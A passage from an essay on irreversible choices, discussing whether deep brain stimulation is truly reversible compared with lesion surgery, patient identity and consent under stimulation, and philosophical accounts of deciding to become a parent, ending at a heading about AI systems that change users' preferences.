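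Lesion surgery and deep brain stimulation (DBS) begin in much the same way. To make a lesion, according to *Functionele Neurochirurgie*, a guide from the Dutch society of neurosurgeons (NVVN), the surgeon passes a thin probe through a small hole in the skull, tests its position with a current, and then heats the tip to destroy the surrounding cells. Surgeons make similar lesions to treat some psychiatric disorders. Nobody knows exactly how DBS works, but Meier and D'Sa's *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (2025) mentions the hypothesis that the current inhibits the neurons around the electrode. If so, DBS acts like a lesion that lasts only while the current is on.

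Pugh (2019) notes in *No going back?* that for Parkinson's disease, DBS had fewer adverse effects than lesioning and improved patients' functioning more, so it has largely replaced lesioning where both are available. He knew of no published comparison for psychiatric disorders, so the choice there has to depend on other things. With DBS, clinicians can adjust the current, and researchers can try different targets if they are unsure which part of the brain to treat. But a lesion costs less, needs no upkeep and doesn't depend on the patient's continued cooperation. Many people think DBS is the better choice because it is reversible.

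History helps explain why they care so much about it. Stahl and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors performed more than 60,000 lobotomies and other psychosurgical operations between 1936 and 1956. Lobotomies left some patients apathetic, confused or unable to behave appropriately in company, and killed others.

### What remains when the current stops

Stahl and colleagues warn against taking "reversible" at face value, because inserting the electrodes can itself damage brain tissue beyond repair. Pugh accepts this, citing post-mortem studies of patients with movement disorders that found small amounts of damage, including scarring. He also cites two patients who developed epilepsy after DBS for chronic pain, and early evidence of psychiatric effects, independent of the current, in people with depression.

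Some of the benefit can also outlast the current. Dystonia is a disorder in which involuntary muscle contractions twist the body into abnormal postures. Ruge, Cif and colleagues (2011), in *Shaping reversibility?*, studied ten patients who had the same genetic form of dystonia and had received DBS for at least four and a half years. When the researchers switched off the current for two days, the patients' symptoms did not change on average, which suggested that years of stimulation had reorganised the brain's control of movement. But the patients varied considerably, and those whose brains were more plastic during stimulation, meaning that their connections changed more easily, kept more of the benefit without it.

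Two days may be too short a test. Ruge, Tisch and colleagues (2011), in *Deep Brain Stimulation effects in Dystonia*, note that the best effect often comes only weeks or months after stimulation starts, so it might also take weeks or months to wear off. Ruge, Cif and colleagues (2014), in *Longterm deep brain stimulation withdrawal*, examined patients with severe dystonia who stayed well with the device off. They found changes in the brain's motor circuits that went beyond normal fluctuation, and they warn that the symptoms might return. Patients therefore can't safely assume that they no longer need the device, and in severe dystonia a sudden loss of stimulation can be a medical emergency.

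The philosopher Jennifer Mundale made a more general objection in 2016. As Pugh reports it, nobody has enough long-term data to know whether DBS is reversible after many years, so we should be less confident that it is. This matters most in psychiatry, because psychiatric disorders typically begin much earlier in life than Parkinson's disease, and a patient who gets a stimulator at 25 may use it for fifty years.

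Stahl and colleagues want the law to treat psychiatric DBS as psychosurgery, which more than half of US states already regulate. Their case depends mainly on the purpose of the operation, though doubts about reversibility support it. Surgeons who use DBS for psychiatric disorders intend to change thoughts, feelings or behaviour, as lobotomists did. The argument from purpose would hold even if the effects of DBS were fully reversible, because patients need protection from people who would alter their minds without proper consent.

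### Reversible to what degree, and by whom

Pugh divides the claim that DBS is reversible into a descriptive claim, that DBS has reversible effects, and an evaluative claim, that these effects make it morally preferable to lesioning, other things being equal. He agrees that some effects of DBS are irreversible, but thinks its defenders never needed to deny this. How reversible a treatment is as a whole depends on how many of its effects are reversible and how important those are.

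To refute the evaluative claim, a critic would have to show that the lasting effects of DBS matter about as much as those of a lesion. Showing that they are permanent is not enough, because a scar and an amputation are both permanent but differ greatly in how much they matter. Pugh sees little evidence that scarring from the electrodes has made patients with movement disorders worse off, though he concedes to Mundale that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. Lasting relief from dystonia doesn't seem to him a reason for concern, since it is a benefit and appears only after years in which the patient could have stopped the stimulation.

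That reply is convincing for dystonia, but it would be much less convincing for a change of character. If years of stimulation made someone permanently more reckless, the recklessness might be why she had never wanted to stop. Meier and D'Sa think changes that are reversible at first could conceivably become permanent after long stimulation, and they want doctors to tell patients about this possibility.

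Pugh also distinguishes between a change that merely ends and a change that someone can end. In *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery*, a short post, he imagines a friend reassuring someone in bed with a cold that its effects are entirely reversible. The patient might reasonably ask for someone to reverse them now. Her cold is reversible in the weak sense that it isn't permanent. It is not reversible in what Pugh calls the "full-blooded" sense, which also requires some control over whether and when the change ends. (By a permanent change he means one from which there is no going back, which is stronger than a change that nobody will in fact undo.)

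The distinction applies to brain surgery as follows.

| Effect | Does it end? | Can someone decide when? |
|---|---|---|
| Relief and side effects that depend on the current | Yes, often within hours of switching off | Yes |
| Temporary effects of inserting the electrodes | Yes, typically soon after surgery | No |
| Relief that outlasts years of stimulation | Uncertain | No |
| Scarring around the electrodes | Probably not | No |
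| Destruction of cells by a heated probe | No | No |

### What control is worth

Pugh concedes that reversibility isn't always an advantage. Although permanence makes a harm worse, a permanent benefit is better than one that lasts only as long as someone maintains a device. If a lesion and DBS relieved a patient's symptoms equally well, the lesion would spare her the upkeep and its risks.

Suppose a lesion or DBS is worth +10 to a patient if it suits her and −20 if it changes her in a way she can't bear, and let $p$ be the chance of that unbearable change. She can't undo a lesion, so it is worth $10(1-p) - 20p$, or $10 - 30p$. With DBS, she can switch off the current and return to 0. If she keeps it on, the upkeep takes away 1, so DBS is worth $9(1-p)$. DBS is then better only if $p$ is above 1/21, or about 5%. Permanence would therefore be an advantage in an operation that doctors understood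 well and that rarely went wrong, because the patient would avoid the upkeep. This calculation leaves out the dangers of surgery and the bad weeks before she switches off the current, both of which would favour the lesion or make no difference.

Pugh therefore relies more on autonomy than on well-being. A patient can consent to a lesion only once, before she knows how it will affect her. With DBS she can find out and then decide whether to continue. She can also stop if a side effect occurs, which matters because many people would accept a small risk of a side effect but not the side effect itself. Finally, some treatments may be transformative experiences, which teach a person something she could not have known beforehand and change what she cares about. It is hard to give informed consent to such a change in advance, but DBS lets a patient try it without committing permanently.

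These arguments assume that the patient, or someone acting for her, can get the settings changed. Stahl and colleagues describe the aftermath of BROADEN, a trial of DBS for depression that the manufacturer ended when an analysis put its chance of success at no more than 17.2%. Some participants said afterwards that they had struggled to find doctors who would take over their care. A patient without such a doctor cannot get the settings changed, even though the device is adjustable.

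Even with a willing doctor, the patient may find it hard to judge whether to stop. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) compares DBS with drugs. A drug wears off, so a patient decides every day whether to take more, often when its effects are weak. The current continues unless someone stops it, so she will usually be under its influence when she considers stopping it.

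### Manic and mobile, or competent and bedridden

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch patient who had been receiving DBS for advanced Parkinson's disease for three years when the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting gave him both a clear mind and acceptable movement. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) recall that the margin for achieving both had narrowed as his disease progressed.

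The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind if the stimulation was off, or on a psychiatric ward if it was on, manic but able to move and take care of himself. With the stimulation off, his doctors considered him competent to decide. He chose to have it on, and in accordance with his wishes they had him legally committed to a psychiatric hospital.

Pugh uses the case to show why full-blooded reversibility matters. The man had experienced both conditions, so he knew far more about his options than anyone can know before an irreversible operation. That seems right, but he may still not have seen both options clearly, because he chose while suffering from the condition he wanted to escape. Mania may lead a man to underestimate his debts, and being unable to get out of bed may similarly lead him to underestimate how bad another year of mania will be.

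His doctors still had good reason to let him decide for his stimulated self while the current was off, because only then could he understand and weigh the facts. That reason doesn't depend on his unstimulated condition being more natural or having come first. Other patients need the current on to do this. Meier and D'Sa invent a patient called Margaret, whose stimulator controls epileptic seizures that would otherwise stop her from following a complicated decision. They call this a threshold effect, because the current moves her across the legal threshold for being able to decide. They argue that if a patient with a stimulator seems unable to make a decision, her doctors should try the opposite setting before anyone decides for her.

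But being competent on one afternoon doesn't obviously entitle someone to bind himself for life. Once the current was on again, the Dutch patient could no longer competently withdraw his consent. Because the stimulation was reversible, his doctors could have switched it off from time to time and asked him again. This would have protected him against a mistake, but each time he would have returned to the immobility he had chosen to avoid.

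### When both states can decide

If a patient is competent in both states, we can't use competence to decide which one has authority. Meier and D'Sa illustrate this with another fictional patient, Ruth, whose stimulator relieves her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She also has bowel cancer. A simpler operation would give her a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste, and make her more comfortable, but it would leave the cancer. A harder operation would try to remove it. Ruth understands both options equally well whether the current is on or off. With it on, she feels pessimistic and prefers the simpler operation, but with it off, she feels able to face the harder one.

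This is a supra-threshold effect, meaning that the current changes what a competent patient chooses. To detect such effects, Meier and D'Sa suggest that doctors offer to ask the patient twice, once in each state, waiting in between for the change of setting to take effect. If her answers differ, the doctors could follow one of five strategies.

| Strategy | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
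| Follow the answer she gives in her usual state | She will probably live with the result in that state | Her usual setting may change |
| Follow her latest answer | She has had the most time to think | It may come from a state she is rarely in |
| Follow her earliest answer | It often comes from her usual state | She had the least time and information, and the law lets her change her mind |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state, then ask again | She can consider both sets of reasons | It takes a long time and may not produce agreement |
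| Look for a treatment she would choose in both states | It removes the conflict | There may be no such treatment, and the search may narrow her options |

Meier and D'Sa want these checks to produce more authentic preferences, but they don't say which strategy is best, because that depends on what "authentic" means. If it means "free from outside influence", the answer a patient gives with the current off takes priority. But after ten years with a stimulator, a patient may regard its effects as part of who she is.

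Ruth's decision is serious enough that it seems worth taking the time to show her the reasons she gave in each state. If she still gives two answers, she can't choose between them from a neutral state, because the current is always either on or off. Her doctors could consider which answer fits better with the rest of her life, but doctors rarely know a patient well enough to tell. Ruth's own view of her low mood may be a better guide. If she regards it in both states as an unwanted side effect, she has her own reason to discount a choice that depends on it, whatever one thinks about authenticity.

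These checks have limits. Switching off a stimulator that treats a psychiatric disorder may cause extreme distress or endanger the patient. A doctor also can't require a competent patient to change her settings before accepting her decision. And if Ruth chooses an operation while her stimulator is off, she can't undo it by switching the stimulator on again the next day.

### Becoming a different person

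Some patients say that DBS has made them a different person. If that were literally true, Ruth's two answers would come from two people, and doctors would have to decide whose body it was. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) separates several things people mean by such remarks.

Numerical identity is what makes someone today the same individual as someone last year. According to one theory, animalism, a person is a human animal and continues to exist as long as that animal is alive. On this view, DBS can't turn a patient into someone else.

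Derek Parfit's theory depends instead on psychological connections, such as remembering an event, acting on an earlier intention or continuing to hold a belief. A person is strongly connected from one day to the next if she has at least half as many direct connections as nearly every actual person has over a day. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, and Parfit thinks a person can't survive without it. If people normally keep at least 10,000 connections overnight, a patient would have to keep fewer than 5,000 to break the chain. Someone who becomes manic loses some intentions and gains some strange beliefs, but she still speaks her language, recognises her friends and remembers her childhood.

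Pugh therefore thinks DBS is highly unlikely to threaten numerical identity. If it had turned the Dutch patient into a numerically different person, his decision would have committed somebody else to a psychiatric hospital. Switching off the current would also have ended that other person's existence, so it would be hard to call it treatment.

Patients who say they have become a different person more plausibly mean their narrative identity, which concerns who someone is rather than whether she still exists. Marya Schechtman holds that people make sense of themselves through a story about their lives, which they must be able to explain and which must fit the facts. She thinks DBS can threaten this identity because a patient may be unable to explain a new desire caused by the current as part of her own development. Françoise Baylis replies that the patient's consent to the treatment can provide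 that explanation. She adds that illness also disrupts people's stories, so the claim about DBS would be trivial if every disruption counted as a threat to identity.

Baylis's reply works well for effects that a patient expected and wanted, but some patients with Parkinson's disease have become hypersexual after DBS. "I agreed to brain surgery for my tremor" explains how such a desire arose, but it doesn't give the patient a reason to regard it as hers. Pugh also describes the view of Witt and colleagues, who look at what changed instead of how. They are most concerned about changes to core attitudes, on which a person's other attitudes depend. By this test, a new taste in music would matter little, even if a current caused it, while the loss of a lifelong faith would matter a great deal.

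Patients may also feel estranged from themselves, which is different from losing their identity in any of these senses. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues found two kinds of estrangement among people with Parkinson's disease. In deteriorative estrangement, patients feel they have got worse and are powerless to prevent it. In restorative estrangement, they feel they have regained something of the person they were before the illness. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues found that patients may dislike a change and still think it shows who they really are. As Pugh concludes, doctors who ask only whether patients like their changes will not fully understand why the changes matter to them.

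### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that DBS changes personality is weak. According to Pugh and colleagues, a review by Gilbert and colleagues found that only 12.5% of first-hand primary studies offered significant evidence of a link between DBS and changes in personality, identity or related characteristics. The eight primary studies that investigated such changes had no control groups, so the changes could have other causes. For example, a patient whose tremor stops after twenty years has to adjust to being well, which can strain her marriage regardless of how the current affects her brain. DBS may also reveal psychiatric symptoms that the movement disorder had hidden.

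Pugh and colleagues agree that the changes seem relatively rare and that philosophers have given them more attention than their frequency warrants. But they doubt that the controlled trials Gilbert's group asked for could always identify the cause. Researchers can compare a patient with the current on and off. If her personality changes when it is on but her symptoms don't improve, the current is probably responsible. If her symptoms improve and her personality stays the same, that shows that recovery doesn't have to change people. Often, however, her symptoms improve and her personality changes at the same time. If both effects also disappear together, the comparison can't show whether the current or the recovery changed her personality.

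To separate them, researchers would need a control group whose symptoms had improved just as much without DBS. Such patients are hard to find, because doctors often use DBS only when other treatments have failed. Pugh and colleagues also think the cause matters less than whether the change is good or bad for the patient. This is largely true for a patient deciding whether to continue DBS, but the cause affects what her doctors can do. If the current is spreading to the wrong part of the brain, they may be able to steer it away. If she is struggling to adjust to recovery, a lesion that relieved her symptoms equally well would probably have caused the same problem, and she may need counselling more than new stimulation settings.

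Standard questionnaires may miss the changes. Pugh cites a study by Lewis and colleagues of 27 patients with Parkinson's disease, who in interviews described important changes that the personality scales had not detected. Normal scores therefore may not mean that nothing has changed, though interviews can't show that the current caused the changes. Later studies have looked at narrower traits. Meier and D'Sa cite one from 2024 that observed changes in risk aversion, and one from 2023 as evidence that stimulation can affect how many factors a patient can consider. Such traits are easier to measure than personality and are directly relevant to decisions like Ruth's.

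### Switching off after four years

Suppose a woman has DBS for Parkinson's disease and it makes her impulsive. Over four years she leaves her husband, spends her savings and makes new friends, and then she asks her doctor to switch the device off. Her impulsiveness may disappear within hours, but her husband may have remarried. Switching off the device restores the earlier state if the state description lists only her symptoms and temperament, but not if it also includes her marriage and savings.

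Pugh rightly sets aside the mere fact that a patient once had a treatment. But the divorce still affects whom this woman lives with. Pugh himself says that doctors should keep in mind how past events limit which states a patient can return to. For her, those limits may matter far more than a little scar tissue.

The earlier state may also be the wrong baseline. Without DBS she would still be four years older, and her Parkinson's disease would have progressed. Her movements with the device off may therefore be much worse than they were before surgery, but about the same as they would have been without it. Her doctors can reasonably estimate how her disease would have developed, but nobody can estimate nearly as well whether her marriage would have lasted.

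If animalism or Parfit's theory is right, she has been the same individual throughout, so there is no missing person to bring back by switching off the current. Her narrative identity can't return to what it was, because any truthful story of her life now has to include those four years. Switching off may end a feeling of estrangement, but it may also cause one in a patient who felt that DBS had given her back her old self, because she could lose that self again.

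Meier and D'Sa point out that memories alone prevent a complete return to an earlier condition. Someone who regrets what she did under stimulation might wish that switching off the current would also erase her memories of it. But such a switch would remove much of what makes DBS valuable for consent, because a patient can compare life with and without the current only if she remembers one while living the other. If switching off restored her earlier mind completely, she would know no more about the treatment than when she first agreed to it.

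## Becoming a parent: a choice that changes the values by which it is judged

A patient with a brain stimulator can ask her doctor to switch it off and compare life with and without the current. A mother can't make the same kind of comparison, because even if she gives her baby up for adoption, she can't go back to being someone who never had one. By the time she knows what parenthood is like, she may also have stopped caring about the things that once made her hesitate.

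This is a problem for two ideas we used for sterilisation. To calculate the value of keeping the choice open, we gave each outcome a fixed score and assumed that a woman who waited would find out whether she wanted a child. The second assumption holds only if her wish develops in the same way whatever she does. But many people come to value life as a parent because they have a child, and they could wait twenty years without discovering this about themselves. The scores may also change once the child arrives, so we have to ask whether to use her scores from before or after.

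Using regret to guide the choice has a similar defect. Suppose a woman would be glad to have had a child if she had one, and equally glad to be childless if she didn't. She would regret neither choice, so asking what she would regret can't help her decide.

### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, argued that ordinary decision theory doesn't fit the biggest personal decisions. She returned to the subject in *Big Decisions* (2006). By "opting" she means making a decision that meets four conditions:

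1. It is likely to transform the person's core, meaning her most important beliefs and desires.
2. It is irrevocable. Going back is impossible or prohibitively expensive.
3. She knows this, and she believes that she has at least two viable options.
4. The option she rejects stays with her as a "shadow presence", against which she may measure how well her life has gone.

After most decisions, people can apologise, pay compensation or back out, and return to roughly where they were. Ullmann-Margalit argues that after opting, even the idea of going back may make no sense, because the person who would go back is no longer the person who made the choice. She can wish to be her old self only in the way she might wish to be someone else, such as a Rothschild.

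The third condition separates opting from two other ways of making the same kind of change, converting and drifting. A person who converts feels that she has no choice, as the apostle Paul presumably did on the road to Damascus, and afterwards she condemns her old life. A person who drifts makes a series of decisions without noticing that together they amount to a big one. Ullmann-Margalit cites psychologists who report that people sometimes drift into marriages and careers, and that lawbreakers often drift into a life of crime.

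People can drift into parenthood too. A couple move in together, become careless about contraception, and find that they are going to have a baby. Others drift into childlessness by putting off the decision until it is too late, though no single month's delay made them childless. A rule such as "think hard before you do anything irreversible" would not have helped any of them, because they never reached a moment when it seemed to apply.

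This also complicates the most practical advice on big decisions, which is to break them into small, reversible steps. Ullmann-Margalit suggests living with a man before marrying him, or teaching abroad for a term before emigrating. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes the same strategy as testing the waters. It is good advice for marriage, but drifters also take small steps, and they differ in not seeing where the steps lead. Parenthood also has one step that nobody can make small. Looking after a nephew for a weekend is reversible, but it tests only part of parenthood, because he goes back to his parents afterwards.

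### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that the usual way of deciding whether to have a child can't be rational. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are supposed to decide by imagining what having a child would be like for them and comparing it with life without one.
2. To choose rationally in this way, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome.
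3. Some experiences are so new that nobody can know what they are like without having them.
4. Having one's first child is such an experience.
5. So a childless person can't assign a value to it, and can't rationally decide either to have a child or to remain childless on this basis.

The claim about new experiences rests on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows all the science of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Paul adds that Mary also can't know beforehand whether she will find red delightful or terrifying. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, and personally transformative if it also changes what the person most cares about. Paul thinks having a child is both for most people.

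Decision theorists have devised rules for people who don't know how likely the outcomes are. One is to choose the option with the best worst case, as when a cautious diner at an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak because a bad steak is better than bad seafood. To use this rule, she must know roughly how good or bad each meal could be. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, or anything like it can't say how bad the worst case is. According to Paul, would-be parents are in the same position, so they can't use the rule either.

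Paul criticizes the modern idea that we should decide whether to have children by looking inside ourselves to find out whether parenthood would make us happy. She doesn't conclude that people shouldn't have children. They can choose on other grounds, as people did when they needed an heir or more help on the farm.

### Asking other people

A woman could ask parents what it is like to have a child, but Paul argues that description cannot convey this, just as it cannot convey the taste of Vegemite, and that other people's children are too different from one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's objection that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, provides at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that Harman may have had enough similar experience to know what it is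 like. In that case, having a child would not have been transformative for her, because the relevant transformation had already happened.

A woman who can't know what an experience is like may still know something about how good it is. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that partial knowledge is often enough for a reasonable estimate. In one of their examples, everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, so looking into it seems rational. This seems right, and if it is, the second half of Paul's argument fails, because someone can estimate the value of an experience without being able to imagine it.

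Paul's first answer is that relying on statistics can lead to bizarre advice. She cites surveys in which no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than people without children, and says that anyone who simply followed them would have to stay childless, however much she wanted a baby. That conclusion seems hasty, because the averages include both people who longed for children and people who had them by accident, so they don't show how parenthood would affect a woman who has wanted a child for years. The philosopher Sarah Moss makes a related point in Paul's favour. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one doesn't know that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is 50%, and when deciding whether to become a parent, she may not even know which group's statistics apply to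 her.

Paul also answers that a woman who relies on testimony isn't choosing authentically, because she is no longer basing her choice on what the experience would be like for her. But we regularly take advice from people who know more, and it isn't clear why asking her sister first should make the choice less her own.

The critics therefore have the stronger case on this point. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, goes further and argues that such choices cause no difficulty for standard theories. But better information would not remove the problem of changing values. Suppose a perfectly reliable friend tells a woman that she will love being a mother and will lose interest in her research. She now knows all she needs to know about her future feelings. She may still be horrified at the thought of not caring about her research, and knowing that she won't be horrified later may be exactly what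 bothers her.

### Wanting to want, and wanting to find out

Perhaps a woman deciding whether to become a parent should consult her higher-order preferences, that is, her preferences about what to prefer. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives an example where this could help. Giang values seriousness and has no patience for jokes, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He thinks his friend Gail strikes the right balance. If spending time with her will make him more like her, his present self already approves of the change.

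Becoming a parent can also change a person's higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what preferences to have. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. Before the change he didn't want a boring person's preferences, and afterwards he was content to have them. On whether he chose rightly, Ullmann-Margalit asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

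In her 2014 book, Paul proposed that a woman can ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, instead of whether she would enjoy it. She can answer this from her present point of view, because the curiosity is hers now. But curiosity applies to almost anything. Reaching old age without children would be just as new to her, and she could want to discover what that is like too. Agnes Callard objects that wanting revelation for its own sake gives no way of valuing one revelation above another. Curiosity also seems a poor reason to create a child, who will have to live with the result.

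Callard's own account relies on aspiration. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet say what is good about it, but she has a vague idea that there is something worth learning, and she can act on that idea as her understanding improves. Callard thinks many parents prepare in this way for years, so the change is less abrupt than Paul suggests. This fits people who have long hoped for a child, but it explains little about the man who was afraid of becoming boring, because he didn't aspire to be like his friends.

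### Weighing present and later selves

Pettigrew struggled for more than ten years to decide whether to adopt a child. He had seen friends come to prefer time with a new child to time with old friends, and thought the same might happen to him. His solution, summarised in the Open for Debate blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), is to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of them all, so it should use a weighted average of their values.

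Suppose a woman rates parenthood at −2 now and would rate it at +8 if she became a parent. Staying childless scores 0 for her present self and for the older, childless self she would become. If her past self has no weight and her present self has weight $w$, parenthood is worth

$$V = w \times (-2) + (1 - w) \times 8 = 8 - 10w$$

With equal weights ($w$ = 0.5), parenthood scores +3, so she should have a child. If her present self has a weight of 0.9, parenthood scores −1, so she should not. The verdict changes at 0.8.

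She can't be sure that her values will change, but the method can allow for that. If she has a probability $q$ of coming to rate parenthood at +8, and otherwise keeps rating it at −2, parenthood scores $5q - 2$ with equal weights. She should have a child if $q$ is above 40%. Surveys of parents could help her estimate $q$, even though she can't learn from them what parenthood feels like.

The figures are also comparable only if one unit is worth the same to both selves. If a parent's +8 is worth only +2 on her earlier self's scale, the verdict changes at a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8. Pettigrew offers a method for matching the scales, but Paul doubts that such comparisons are meaningful. She also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like strangers whose votes must be counted, although the hard part is for the person to understand how one of those selves could be her.

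### What could justify a weight

Pettigrew says we owe something to our future selves because they have to live with our decisions. We may also owe something to a past self who made sacrifices for us. A woman who went without holidays in her twenties to save for a family may owe something to the wishes she had then. He thinks she may favour her present values a little, but admits that this leaves a wide range of possible weights. In the example, weights of 0.7 and 0.85 lead to opposite decisions.

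She could weight each self by how long it lasts. If she expects to keep her present values for two more years and then to be a devoted mother for forty, her present self gets a weight of about 0.05, and parenthood scores about +7.5. But the same method would favour joining a sect that permanently converts its members, because her converted self would last for the rest of her life and so get most of the weight.

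She could instead follow Derek Parfit's suggestion that it may be reasonable to care less about a future self who has fewer psychological connections to the present one. That would give her less reason to join the sect, since she would have little in common with the convert she would become. But it would also count against any deep change for the better, and possibly against having a child.

Neither method distinguishes parenthood from the sect, because both ignore how the new values came about. If that process matters, she has to judge it before she can set the weight. Otherwise, she is likely to pick 0.9 because she doesn't want a baby, or 0.5 because she does, and the result will only reflect the preference she started with.

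### How many people are sorry

Most parents do not say that they regret having children. In surveys of representative samples in the US and Germany, about 7–8% of parents said they did (Piotrowski, 2021, *How many parents regret having children*; misprinted figure corrected in 2024). Piotrowski's own two studies found more regret in Poland than in either country. They used national samples of 1,175 and 1,280 people, one of them a representative sample of young Poles.

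In Poland, parents who regretted having children had worse physical and mental health, more adverse experiences in their own childhood and more burnout as parents. Regret was also associated with finances, marital status and having a child with special needs. These associations don't show what causes what, since exhaustion may lead to regret, or a parent who never wanted the role may find it more exhausting. But they suggest that some parents regret the conditions in which they had to raise a child. A childless person could partly foresee those conditions, such as the cost of childcare, even without knowing what it is like to love their own baby.

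The figures probably understate regret. Few people like to say they wish they hadn't had their children, and Piotrowski found that parents with regrets were more vulnerable to what others thought of them. A parent may also love her child and still think another life would have suited her better, and a yes-or-no question can't record both.

Regret about childlessness is harder to measure, because childless people include those who never wanted children, those who couldn't have them, and those who kept putting it off. For people who chose childlessness, the nearest figure comes from CREST, the sterilisation study, in which 6.3% of women who had never given birth regretted the operation. That is close to the American and German figures for parents. But these women regretted the operation rather than childlessness itself, and they had been determined enough to have it, so the figure is weak evidence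 about people who kept putting off having children.

Studies of life satisfaction cover more people but don't measure regret. Paul cites evidence that people who never had children are about as satisfied as parents whose children have left home, while parents with children at home are on average less satisfied. Results differ between studies. One from 2013 found higher satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. None of these studies could assign people to parenthood at random.

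If about 93% of parents and 94% of deliberately childless women don't regret their choice, a woman can expect to be content either way, so the figures give her no reason to choose one over the other. Both groups may be content because they chose what suited them, or because they came to value what they had.

### When being glad proves too little

A person's later endorsement of an irreversible change may not show that it was harmless, because the change may have altered the values she judges it by. Parents often appeal to such endorsement when they tell hesitant friends, "You'll be glad you did it." Supporters of nudges, which steer people towards an option while leaving the others open, use a similar test when they ask whether people end up better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew discusses the worry, raised by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that someone may approve of a nudge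 only because it changed her values.

In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell her it is wonderful. Their enthusiasm doesn't settle whether she should do the same, since becoming a vampire may simply make people enthusiastic about being one.

Successful indoctrination would also pass the test of whether people later regret the change. If a sect completely convinced every recruit, none of its members would regret joining, so by this standard it would do less harm than parenthood, which some parents regret.

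People can also become content with deprivation by adapting to it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences adaptive when people unknowingly trim their desires to fit what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme showed them that it could be different. If contentment proved that they had lost nothing, keeping people from hearing about anything better would be an easy way to prevent harm.

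Later endorsement can also be sincere and reasonable without justifying the decision. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and wouldn't exchange him for the healthy one she could have had. She can predict this today, but it gives her no good reason to conceive now. A parent can be glad that a particular child exists without thinking that the decision to conceive him was right.

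The difference is even clearer if someone forces a woman to have a child. That person has harmed her, even if she loves her son, cannot wish him away, and says she is glad to have him.

### Judging how the values changed

Nussbaum judges the result by an independent standard, a list of capabilities such as health and bodily integrity that everyone should have. This works well for the case of dirty water, but it is less useful for a woman deciding whether to become a mother, since a good life with or without children can contain everything on the list. Other philosophers look at how the new values arose. On this approach, one could ask whether she knew what motherhood would involve and could have refused, how the change worked, and whether she can still criticise it.

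The lack of prior consent explains what is wrong with forced motherhood, but consent alone can't make a change acceptable. Pascal advised unbelievers who accepted his wager to behave as if they believed until belief came. Someone could join a sect in the same spirit, knowing that it would take away her ability to doubt. Prior consent isn't always necessary for a change to be acceptable, either. A couple may welcome an unplanned pregnancy, and most of us would not call their later love for the child suspect because they hadn't planned to have it.

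Requiring that new values come only from good reasons would be too strict, because it would condemn ordinary parental love. A mother's devotion doesn't come from weighing evidence that her baby deserves it. Paul notes that pregnancy and breastfeeding bring enormous hormonal changes, and that new fathers' hormones change too. John Christman, who works on autonomy, proposes a less strict test: whether a person would object to how her values developed if she saw the process clearly. Most parents would not object to the hormones, while many members of a sect would object if they found out that their leaders had lied to them. But a sufficiently thorough sect could also teach its members not to mind the lies, and their values would then pass the test.

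That makes the ability to criticise the choice afterwards especially important. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, disputes Ullmann-Margalit's claim that people can't assess their most basic values by reasoning. She points out that people do abandon communism or life on a kibbutz, usually after seeing where it has led. Someone who can still notice disagreeable results and count them against her new values can still correct those values. On this view, it is partly reassuring that 7–8% of parents admit to regret. Their regret shows that having a child doesn't automatically make people approve of having one, so the approval of the other parents is better evidence for the choice than unanimous approval from the vampires would be.

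| Change | Is she glad later? | Did she know, and could she refuse? | Can she still criticise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthood she chose | Usually | Yes, though not what it would feel like | Yes |
| Motherhood someone forced on her | Perhaps glad of the child | No | Yes |
| A sect that lies to recruits and punishes doubt | Usually | No | Hardly |
| Adaptation to poverty | Often resigned, sometimes content | No | More so once she knows of alternatives |

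Elster suggested distinguishing adaptation from learning by reversing the circumstances. Suppose a villager prefers the village, moves to the city and comes to prefer the city. If she prefers the village again as soon as she moves back, she is merely adapting to wherever she lives. If she still prefers the city, she has probably learned something about it. A parent can't take this test, because she can't become childless again to see whether her old preferences return. But she can say whether anyone deceived her, whether she was free to refuse, and whether she could tell her friends if she regretted having a child.

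## AI systems that change what their users want

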